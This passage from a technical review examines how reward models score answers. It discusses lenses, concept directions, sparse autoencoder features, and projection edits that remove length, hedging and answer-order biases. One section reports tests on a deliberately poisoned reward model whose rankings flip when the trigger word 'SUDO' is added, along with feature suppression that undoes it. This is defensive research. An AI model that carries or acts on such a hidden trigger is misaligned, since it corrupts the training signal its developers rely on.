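$$w_r\cdot(A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell) = (A_\ell^{\top}w_r)\cdot h_\ell + w_r\cdot c_\ell,$$

which is just one new vector and one constant per layer. A tuned reward lens is thus an ordinary linear regression from each layer's activations to the final score. Nadaf reports no such regression. If it predicted the score well from layer 15, the depth of 0.90 would mostly reflect a change of direction.

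Several results from language models suggest that reading early layers along the reward head's direction might miss information about preferences. In Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues could predict the model's preferences from layer 2, with a correlation of about 0.6. The directions they found in early layers were nearly at right angles to those in late layers, and probes trained on early layers worked badly on late ones. Reading the early layers along the late direction would have missed most of this information.

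Sinha and colleagues trained probes at each layer of three small language models, using the difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers. The probes separated the answers best in early-middle or middle-late layers, depending on the model and its training. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) replaces one layer's activations in a language model with those from a preference-tuned version of the same model, and measures how the relative probability of the preferred answer changes. This intervention also points to the middle of the network.

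A linear regression might still miss early information. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) gave the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". The logit lens never recovered the next word in layers 0 to 15, but a small nonlinear network recovered it from layer 5 with 91% accuracy. A tuned lens recovered answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, which was not enough to close the gap with the nonlinear network.

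Some evidence also supports late formation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compares a policy's hidden states for different answers. Answers with opposite preference labels have less similar states than answers with the same label, and this difference grows steadily with depth. The comparison uses the whole vector, so it doesn't depend on a direction taken from the last layer. But steady growth differs from a preference that mostly appears in the last tenth of the network.

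The late layers also affect the output. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half mattered about as much as earlier ones for predicting the next token, although later layers depended on them much less. They conclude that the second half mainly uses information already present to refine the current prediction. A reward model built on Llama may work similarly, with earlier layers detecting an error or a refusal and the last few weighting and combining such features into a score.

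Even a successful tuned lens would not show that the network forms its preference early. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a tuned lens mainly estimates what a model is likely to predict, rather than what it is computing at that layer. A regression could predict the final score from signs of a refusal before the reward model has given the refusal any weight. Later layers may also overwrite what a lens finds at an earlier one, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains. The depth of 0.90 is therefore where the gap between the answers lines up with the reward head in Skywork, but the information behind that gap could have been present in much earlier layers.

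### Concept directions

Nadaf also used $w_r$ to test which concepts raise the score. For each of six concepts, such as hedging, the library takes pairs of texts in which one has more of the concept than the other, averages the differences between their hidden states, and scales the result to length 1 to get a direction $v$. The cosine between $v$ and $w_r$ is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The library then adds $\alpha v$ to the last token's activations for six values of $\alpha$ from −2 to 2. It fits a line to the change in score as $\alpha$ varies, and Nadaf calls the slope causal.

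In the table below, the last column for each model is the slope divided by the cosine, which Nadaf does not report.

| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | Skywork: ratio | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: slope | ArmoRM: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
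| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

Skywork's scores changed almost perfectly linearly. Nadaf sees this as strong evidence that the model represents properties such as agreement as linear directions.

Whether that follows depends on where the library adds the vector. By default it takes concept directions from the final layer, and Nadaf's worked example runs the analysis without choosing another. After the final layer, only the normalisation and the head remain. Leaving the normalisation aside, adding $\alpha v$ there changes the score by

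$$w_r\cdot(h+\alpha v) - w_r\cdot h = \alpha\, w_r\cdot v = \alpha\,\|w_r\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $w_r$. This is a straight line for every vector $v$, including a random one. Its slope is the cosine times the length of $w_r$, so the ratio of slope to cosine should be the same for every concept. Normalisation rescales all the slopes by roughly the same amount, as long as the added vector is short compared with $h$.

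On Skywork the ratio is nearly constant, at about 2.9. The straight lines therefore just reflect the head's linearity, and the slopes give almost no information beyond the cosines. On ArmoRM the ratio varies by a factor of two, which might be expected because the cosines use an average direction that the model's real head doesn't use.

The cosines are also less informative than they look. At the final layer, again leaving normalisation aside, $w_r$ times the difference between two hidden states equals the difference between their scores. So the cosine is positive whenever the texts with more of the concept score higher on average than those with less. Scoring the texts directly would give the same sign, and the rewriting tests described earlier do this on far more examples.

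This helps explain why hedging and confidence both have positive cosines of similar size on Skywork, though one would expect opposites to have opposite signs. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of only about 0.016. More probably, the texts with more of either concept are also better in some general way. All six Skywork cosines lie between 0.245 and 0.340, which is consistent with a shared difference in quality.

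Nadaf's own edited answers support the same conclusion. The cosines for confidence and verbosity were positive, but Skywork scored confident versions lower in a test with two pairs and longer versions lower in a test with three. The results for agreement also conflict. With so few pairs, neither set of results reliably shows Skywork's preferences.

Adding a concept vector in the middle of the network would be more informative, because the later layers could then amplify, ignore or reverse it. The effect is hard to predict from a probe's accuracy. Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted preferences even better in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma, but in a pilot with ten pairs, adding its direction shifted Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Much larger additions raised this to no more than 17. Billa found that adding vectors for factual concepts at the middle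 layer of Gemma-2-2B had no effect, although the nonlinear probe could read those concepts there. For Skywork, the final-layer slope follows from the cosine, so it provides a baseline. If adding the same vector at layer 15 gave a different slope, the difference would show how the layers in between change its effect.

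## Sparse autoencoder features in reward models

Nadaf had to choose concepts such as hedging before testing them. A sparse autoencoder trained on the reward model's activations learns directions without this step, and $w_r$ gives the amount each one adds to the score.

### The score as a sum of features

The autoencoder rewrites the final hidden state as

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon,$$

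where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this answer, $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the reconstruction error, meaning the part of $h$ that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Multiplying by $w_r$, as Nadaf does, and leaving the final normalisation aside gives

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w_r\cdot d_i) + w_r\cdot\varepsilon + c,$$

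where $c$ collects the constants. Each product $w_r\cdot d_i$ is a fixed number that one can compute without running the model on any text.

The earlier example had $w_r=(1,2)$, $h=(4,3)$ and a score of 10. Here is one way to split that score, with invented labels for three features:

| Term | Activation | Direction | $w_r\cdot d_i$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answers the question" | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 8.8 |
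| "Closes politely" | 1.5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Repeats itself" | 0.5 | (0, −1) | −2 | −1.0 |
| Reconstruction error | | (0.1, 0.3) | | 0.7 |

The error accounts for 7% of the score, although its squared length, the usual measure, is only 0.4% of that of $h$. If two answers differed by 1 point, an error of this size could be most of the difference. Ordinary training penalises it no more than an equally long error at right angles to $w_r$, which would not affect the score. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty of $\lambda\,(w_r\cdot\varepsilon)^2$ when training its autoencoder. It analyses a reward network reconstructed from a policy's behaviour, but the same penalty would work for an ordinary reward model.

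The split is also not unique. In the example, 3.75 units of the first direction and 1.75 of the second reproduce $h$ exactly, contributing 8.25 and 1.75 to the score with no penalty for repetition. A dictionary with many more directions than dimensions allows countless splits. Training favours those with few active features, which are easier to read, but the network may not compute the score that way.

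A feature's label is also uncertain, because it is a hypothesis based on sample texts. If the label is correct, the feature should be active on new texts that have the property it names and inactive on similar texts that don't, and changing that property should change the reward model's score.

### Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 post by Riggs and Brinkmann, is an early test of such predictions. Riggs and Brinkmann used a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF. They trained autoencoders on layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20.

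The exact sum above holds only after the last layer. In the middle of the network, later layers still process each feature, so one has to remove the feature and score the answer again. Doing this for all 32,000 features in a layer's dictionary would take too much computing, so Riggs and Brinkmann first used the approximation

$$\text{change in score} \approx -f_i\, d_i\cdot\nabla_h r,$$

where $\nabla_h r$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. One gradient serves every feature at once. (After the last layer the gradient is just $w_r$, which gives back the product in the table.) They averaged gradients over four steps to improve the estimate, kept the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, and ablated those one at a time.

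One feature was active on "I don't know". Ablating it raised the score of one chosen answer from 4.79 to 6.02 but did not change the rejected answer's score, because the feature was not active there. In a test where the intended answer was "I don't know", that answer scored −7.19, lower than an irrelevant sentence about Paris and a "yo mama" joke. Ablating the feature raised the score of every answer on which it was active, but did not close the gap. Punctuation explained part of the remaining gap, since answers with punctuation scored higher.

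Ablating one feature left much of the penalty for repeated text in place. A second feature was active on the punctuation after a repetition. Its cosine similarity with the first was 0.14, which is small but about nine times the typical value for random directions in a space of this size. Ablating both features removed most of the penalty in one example. Averaged over five questions and four paraphrases, ablation had a large effect on exact repetitions, a small effect on paraphrased ones, and none on answers without repetition. Some of the penalty remained even after Riggs and Brinkmann ablated the next few features.

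Web addresses activated separate features for "https", slashes, dots and endings such as "com". Made-up addresses scored below an unrelated fact about Paris, and removing the top five features did not close the gap. By contrast, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score substantially. Removing four related features brought the score back to that of the plain answer in only two of the versions tested. In another version, the score fell substantially but stayed above that of the plain answer.

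The remaining gaps may exist because the dictionary splits one property among more features than the researchers found, because the reconstruction error contains part of it, or because the edited answers differ in other ways. Some labels failed the test. Riggs and Brinkmann could not change the score as expected using features that seemed to be about film titles and famous people, and they now suspect that these features respond to items in a list. They also found features for agreeing with the user, and others that look more like what people want, such as staying on topic and using correct grammar.

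### Objections to the study

One commenter asked whether the autoencoders had helped at all. Without them, a researcher can read high-scoring answers, guess that thanks are rewarded, and check whether adding thanks to another answer raises its score. Riggs replied that features can also reveal accidental changes. For example, a punctuation feature would show that someone shortening an answer had deleted its final full stop. This is a sensible use, but the study did not compare the two approaches. The automated search by Wang and colleagues has since found biases in a much stronger reward model without examining its internals.

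Another commenter found the features very superficial and asked whether the dictionary could only express simple properties or the reward model was really that crude. Riggs blamed the reward model, which was built on a weak language model and separated chosen from rejected answers poorly, and would be very surprised if ChatGPT's reward model had the same faults. The labels were partly responsible too. A third commenter counted the training pairs in which only one answer contained a given phrase:

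| Phrase | Only in the chosen answer | Only in the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 |

A rule against web addresses would agree with the labels on 83% of the pairs where it applies, so the reward model could have learned it without any error in training. The rule may still misrepresent what people want, because working links are often useful and crowdworkers may have disliked addresses that the language model had invented. A rule against "I don't know" has much weaker support, agreeing with the labels on 58% of the pairs where it applies.

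The same commenter suggested that the reward model might score ordinary answers more sensibly than the strange ones in the tests. Riggs thought this was likely in the case of thanks. As far as he knew, the assistant in HH-RLHF never thanked itself and then replied "No problem!", and only said things like "My pleasure" after a user's thanks. A better test of the penalty on web addresses, which Riggs and Brinkmann did not run, would use the 199 pairs with a link in the chosen answer. If the model scores the chosen answers higher in those pairs, other features may be outweighing the penalty, or the address features may respond to something narrower than their labels suggest.

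### Choosing training pairs by their features

*SAFER* uses features to find the preference pairs that teach a reward model about safety. Its researchers trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, starting from Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to activations three-quarters of the way through each network. For each feature they added up its activity at the ends of sentences in all chosen answers, $A_i^+$, and in all rejected answers, $A_i^-$, and computed

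$$s_i = \frac{A_i^+ - A_i^-}{A_i^+ + A_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $A_i^+ + A_i^-$ over features and keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the features with the largest positive or negative scores were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that received the top rating.

In a check of 500 random features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time. But both read the same sample texts, so they could agree on a wrong label. The top-ranked feature, which GPT-4o labeled as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, may be mislabeled. Its reported score of 0.59 implies that it was almost four times as active on chosen answers as on rejected ones, and the chosen answers in these data are usually the safer ones. A feature for discussing or refusing such material would fit this pattern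 better.

The researchers next scored every pair. A pair scored higher the more its chosen answer activated the safe features, and the less it activated the unsafe ones, compared with the rejected answer. They flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. For comparison, they also flipped random pairs and pairs selected by the gap in reward scores. The table shows the 1B model's accuracy on RewardBench. With no labels flipped, its accuracy was 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat.

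| How they selected pairs | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| By score gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |

Flipping about 500 pairs lowered safety accuracy by nine points and had almost no effect on chat. Selecting pairs by their features therefore identifies those that matter for safety in particular, while selecting by score gap does not. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs improved safety accuracy by a smaller amount, from 92.3% to 94.2% for the 1B model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the 3B model. Removing more pairs did not help further.

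These experiments show that the features track safety in the training data. They are little evidence of how the reward model computes its scores, because the researchers never ablated the features. A language model asked to pick the pairs most relevant to safety might do as well. The experiments don't rule this out, because neither of the other selection methods used the content of the answers.

### Building the dictionary into the reward model

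The exact sum requires a dictionary for the last layer, but Riggs and Brinkmann's autoencoder at layer 20 fitted worse than the earlier ones. They suggest that late activations in a reward model may not be sparse combinations of features at all. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, published at the AAAI 2026 conference, avoid the problem by discarding the later layers. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama-3 network, passes the last token's activation through a frozen autoencoder encoder, and scores the answer as

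$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is a learned weight. The version built on an 8B model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active on an answer. There is no reconstruction error, because SARM never converts the features back into an activation.

The exact sum did not reduce accuracy. That version of SARM, which has 4.3 billion parameters after the cut, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for an earlier Skywork reward model built on a full 8B network. Replacing the encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4, so the pretrained features help. SARM did slightly worse than the Skywork model on factuality and safety, and gained most on questions with several equally good answers.

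The labels are less secure than the arithmetic. GPT-4o named these features from texts that activated them:

| GPT-4o's label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | One of the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 | A solution ending with a boxed answer |
| General advice | +7.6 | A comparison of two books that ends "Happy reading!" |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 | An offer to answer further questions |
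| Derogatory and offensive | −8.3 | A joke that insults customers in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 | Instructions to delete evidence of hacking |

The two negative labels fit their texts well. The positive labels are more doubtful, since many of their texts are sentences that could end any complete answer. One sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". SARM reads only the last token, so it would be natural for it to learn features for a proper ending.

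Another feature with a positive weight is labeled "numerical calculations and problem-solving". Two of the texts that activate it appear to answer the same question about heating water, but one concludes with 2,508 joules and the other with 2,496, so at most one can be right. At least in this case, the feature responds to a calculation whether or not the result is right, although other features could still separate the two answers.

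A feature's meaning could also shift during training. Zhang, Shi and colleagues froze the encoder but kept training the layers below it, which can learn to activate a well-rewarded feature on new kinds of text. They collected the texts used to label the features after this training, so the labels at least describe the final model.

The researchers also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for the chosen answers to safety questions and barely changed for other answers. Under the formula, changing this weight cannot affect answers where the feature is inactive, so the new finding is that the feature is active mainly on safe answers.

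### Features behind unstable preferences

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (ICML 2026) studies features that change when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning. The researchers started with pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking in three ways.

- In the paraphrase test, they found the five tokens in each answer with the most influence on the score and had GPT-4o reword them, for up to 15 rounds.
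- In the inserted-phrase test, they added a warning that the content may be harmful to the better answer and a claim to be helpful and safe to the worse one.
- In the trigger test, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt. This applied only to a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data.

The table below shows the results on harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF. The last three columns give the percentage of correctly ranked pairs whose ranking each change reversed.

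| Reward model | Ranked correctly at first (%) | Paraphrase | Inserted phrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 | |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 | |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 | |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 | 92.5 |

The first two columns of reversals are hard to translate into everyday error rates, because the search for paraphrases stopped as soon as the ranking flipped, and many of these pairs probably scored close together to begin with. The study also assumes that people would still prefer the same answer after the changes, which is doubtful in some cases. A reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it warns that it may be misleading.

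To find the features involved, the researchers trained an autoencoder on layer 12 and averaged each feature's activation over each answer. They call a feature unstable if the difference in its activation between the two answers changes a lot, on average, after rewording. Given these differences, a small network identified paraphrased pairs 94.6% of the time for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. The same kind of network given the raw hidden states scored 50.9%, no better than guessing.

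Such a large advantage is surprising, because the features are computed from the hidden states and can't contain information that those states lack. Part of the advantage may come from applying the autoencoder before averaging. The raw version averages the hidden states over all tokens, so a value of +3 on one token and −3 on another cancel to 0. The autoencoder first sets negative values to zero on each token, which leaves an average of 1.5. The study compares its features with several other ways of reading the averaged states, but not with a random dictionary applied token by token. That comparison would show how much the learned features themselves contribute.

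The detector also learned some features of GPT-4o's style, since its accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5% on paraphrases written by Claude. A detector using the raw hidden states did much worse on those paraphrases too, at 53.5%.

To check whether the features cause the reversals, the researchers suppressed the 200 whose activity had risen most and, for comparison, 200 random features in the poisoned model. Suppressing the chosen features restored the right order in 95.1% of pairs reversed by the trigger, against 14.1% for random ones. The figures were 50.4% and 27.0% for inserted phrases, and 35.4% and 34.8% for paraphrases, so there is no good evidence that the features identified for paraphrases caused the changes. The dictionary seems to isolate a planted word or a stock phrase much better than the many small effects of rewording.

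### Why so many features look superficial

Riggs and Brinkmann searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, which favours features that detect gross defects. Suppose repetition lowers a score by 4 points, but only 1% of pairs have one repetitive answer and one that isn't, while relevance shifts the gap by 0.5 points in 60% of pairs. Averaged over all pairs, relevance has more than seven times the effect of repetition (0.30 points against 0.04). But most of the 1.3% of pairs with the largest gaps would contain a repetitive answer, and a search limited to those pairs could miss relevance entirely.

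A similar problem arises with rewards for reasoning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, excluding those in between. Some features separated the two groups, but much of the difference was whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Three simple cues (length, a finished reasoning section and a boxed answer) distinguished the groups with an AUC of 0.70, and a classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 0.83. These rewards came from a reinforcement learning run, not from human preferences, but comparing only extremes carries the same risk for preference rewards. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) similarly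 reports that, in a trained policy, the features that grew with reward were mostly for formatting and the boundaries between reasoning steps.

*SAFER* has the opposite bias, because GPT-4o discarded every feature that did not look highly relevant to safety. Its 32 features show that a reward model can represent something people care about, but not how much of the score depends on it. The published features are therefore not enough to determine how superficial a typical reward model is. They suggest that reward models detect harmful instructions and some forms of irrelevance, but there is little evidence of features that track factual correctness.

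A superficial feature also need not make the whole score superficial, since dozens of other terms can offset it. A fairer measure would be each feature's average effect on the gap between answers over all ordinary pairs,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\,w_i\,\big(z_{i,n}^{\text{chosen}} - z_{i,n}^{\text{rejected}}\big)\right|,$$

where $n$ runs over the $N$ pairs. SARM would be a good model for this calculation because its sum is exact. Researchers could then test the labels of the highest-ranked features with edited answers, including some that differ only in whether a calculation is right.

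## Removing a feature and scoring again

Researchers can also test a reward model by deleting the direction for some property from its activations and scoring the same answers again, instead of rewriting the answers. Riggs and Brinkmann did this with features from a sparse autoencoder. A simpler version requires only a set of answers that have the property and a set that lack it, with no autoencoder.

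### An edit to the reward head

As with Nadaf's concept directions, the direction $p$ comes from a difference of means. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average final hidden states of the two sets, then

$$p = \frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|}.$$

Projection then removes the part of each hidden state that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha=1$ removes all of it. After the last layer only the reward head remains, so the new score is

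$$w_r\cdot h' + b = \big(w_r - \alpha\,(w_r\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h + b.$$

Editing every hidden state is therefore the same as editing $w_r$ once. With $\alpha=1$, the new head is the part of $w_r$ perpendicular to $p$. In the earlier example, $w_r=(1,2)$ gave $h=(4,3)$ a score of 10. If $p=(1,0)$, the new head is $(0,2)$ and the score falls to 6.

The test is informative only on answers that were not used to find $p$. Before the edit, the average score gap between the two sets used to find $p$ is $w_r\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)$. Since $\mu_+-\mu_-$ is a multiple of $p$ and the new head is at right angles to $p$, the gap after the edit is exactly zero, whatever the property is and however the network computes it.

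Projection subtracts a fixed multiple of each answer's position along $p$ from its score. This suits a property that always shifts the score by about the same amount. Suppose a confident tone adds 2 points to correct answers and nothing to incorrect ones, but moves both kinds equally far along $p$. With equal numbers of each, projection subtracts the average effect of 1 point from both, so confidence still raises the scores of correct answers by 1 point and now lowers those of incorrect ones by 1 point. The triple spaces described earlier are a more extreme case. Their effects on different topics nearly cancelled out, so over a mixture of topics $w_r\cdot p$ would be close to zero and projection would change almost nothing.

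Removing $p$ can also change how other properties affect the score. If a second property has direction $q$, its effect goes from $w_r\cdot q$ to $w_r\cdot q-(w_r\cdot p)(p\cdot q)$, which is the same only if $p$ and $q$ are at right angles or $p$ had no effect on the score.

### Length and hedging in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues applied this method to five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (ICML 2026). Three are from Skywork's second series, including Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. The other two are a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

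The length test used school mathematics questions, each with a sampled correct solution and a sampled incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words. A language model then expanded the correct solutions to about 477 words. A reward model that scores solutions on correctness should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one has been expanded. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the correct solution scored higher, before and after projection.

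| Reward model | Short correct solution: before | After | Long correct solution: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. Its 83.7% score on long solutions came from favouring the longer text, and it fell to roughly chance once the length direction was removed. The four newer models instead penalise the expanded solution, sometimes enough to prefer a wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. Projection closed most of the gap for three of the four,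 but barely helped Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. If the expansion introduced mistakes into some solutions, part of the penalty would be justified.

The newer models penalise length in some settings, but on the varied answers in RewardBench 2 their scores all correlate positively with length, at 0.27 to 0.47. Reber and colleagues showed with rewrites that such correlations are a poor guide to how the score changes when a given answer gets longer.

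To test hedging, the researchers used four sets of questions with known answers. The two versions of an answer differed only in whether they began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer hedged and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After projection, the change ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

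Before projection, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B almost always preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged version on questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. It did so 99.7% of the time when it ranked the correct answer first, and 98.6% of the time when it did not. After projection, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The algebra explains why the average preference for plain answers shrank, but not why the remaining preference depends on whether the model ranked the correct answer first. The reward model seems to have had some information about its own certainty, which a nearly uniform penalty on hedging had hidden.

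The edit can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. Complete projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. With $\alpha=0.5$, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35. The direction apparently carried an unwanted preference for confidence in the Qwen model, but mostly useful information in the Llama model.

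### Answer order and familiar styles

The order in which a question lists its options also affects the score. When the correct option in multiple-choice mathematics questions moved between positions A and D, DeBERTa's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, which projection reduced to 4.3. The newer models had smaller standard deviations, from 7.6 to 17.2 points, but projection had little effect on them. The largest reduction was from 10.8 to 7.9, and Skywork-V2-Llama-8B's rose from 7.6 to 7.7. In a second test, which put the options in a sentence instead of a lettered list, DeBERTa favoured the last option and the newer models favoured the first.

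To measure sensitivity to style, Fein and colleagues computed the probability of each of 4,800 answers under ten language models. An answer counts as being in one model's style if that model assigns it a higher probability than the other nine typically do. The correlation between this measure and the reward score averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

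These correlations are weaker evidence than the tests on hedging and length, because nobody varied the style while keeping the content the same. Text to which a capable model assigns high probability may score higher because it is better. Two of the negative correlations for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, −0.21 and −0.18, are with the much older Llama 2 chat models, which fits that explanation. The analysis also pools answers to different prompts, and Bradley-Terry training does not make scores comparable between prompts.

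Fein and colleagues conclude that a linear correction works for length, hedging and answer order, but that style and agreement with the user are resistant to it. The correction could not reduce unjustified agreement without other drawbacks. The results above support a weaker claim about answer order, since the correction worked well on the oldest model but modestly or not at all on the rest.

### What the correction costs

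Averaged over the five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any edit, 70.1% after removing the hedging direction, and 69.3% after removing either the length or the order direction. Removing all of them together also gave 69.3%. In their formal test, the researchers checked only whether an edit lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The largest single loss was 2.2 points, so the conclusion would hold under a stricter test.

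Accuracy can stay the same while the scores change a lot. Removing the hedging direction from one Skywork model reduced the average gap between chosen and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2 points. Since the ideal policy depends on $r/\beta$, shrinking every gap to a quarter would have the same effect as quadrupling $\beta$. A developer who swapped in the edited model without adjusting $\beta$ would get a policy that stayed much closer to its starting point.

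The researchers also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to new prompts, which is closer to how developers use reward models. On open-ended prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In a comparison adjusted for length, a judge preferred the edited model's picks to the original's for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, but the win rate for AllenAI's model was 46.2%. On mathematics, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

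For the open-ended prompts, the researchers found a new length direction from open-ended answers instead of reusing the one from mathematics. A direction found on one kind of text may therefore need to be replaced for another kind.

### Editing features, neurons or the head

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits a different part of the network, removing formatting features in the early layers. It uses sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the base model Llama-3.1-8B. A language model wrote 500 answers in two versions, one with Markdown formatting (headings, bold and lists) and one in plain text. The researchers looked for features whose activity differed strongly and consistently between the versions, and set the top ten to zero while the reward model scored new answers. On the Hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more polished style, accuracy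 rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

The leading candidates were mostly in layers 1 to 3 and were similar across reward models, as expected if the features came from the shared base model. But the search covered only layers 0 to 9, because the dictionaries could not reproduce the reward models' activations in later layers, so it would have missed any formatting features there. Even in layers 0 to 9, passing the activations through a dictionary without removing any features changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points. The cleanest comparison is therefore between reconstructions with and without the ten features.

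*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a method that edits individual neurons. The method looks for neurons whose activity correlates with one of five properties (length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, and overlap with the words of the prompt). It then fixes these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. The reasoning, taken from causal analysis, is that if these neurons have the same values for both answers, any remaining score gap must come through other routes. But a neuron's correlation with length does not prove that length affects the score through that neuron, and other neurons may carry the same information.

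Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with two corrections that don't use the network's internals. One applies a fixed penalty per character. The other, a calibration by Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. These are the results on RM-Bench for the reward model FsfairX. In the Easy part, the better answer has the more polished style.

| Correction | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
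|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Penalty per character | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Calibration by length | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| Editing neurons | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The calibration gained 30 points on the Hard part and lost 29 on the Easy part. It largely replaced a bias towards style with a bias against it, so improvement on the Hard part alone is weak evidence that a reward model judges content better. Editing neurons avoided this trade-off mostly by changing very little. On a smaller reward model, it raised Hard accuracy by 1.9 points and overall accuracy by 0.6. The results were better when the researchers used the edited models to label training data for language models. A Llama policy trained with labels from the edited FsfairX won 51.2% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 49.7% with labels from the original.

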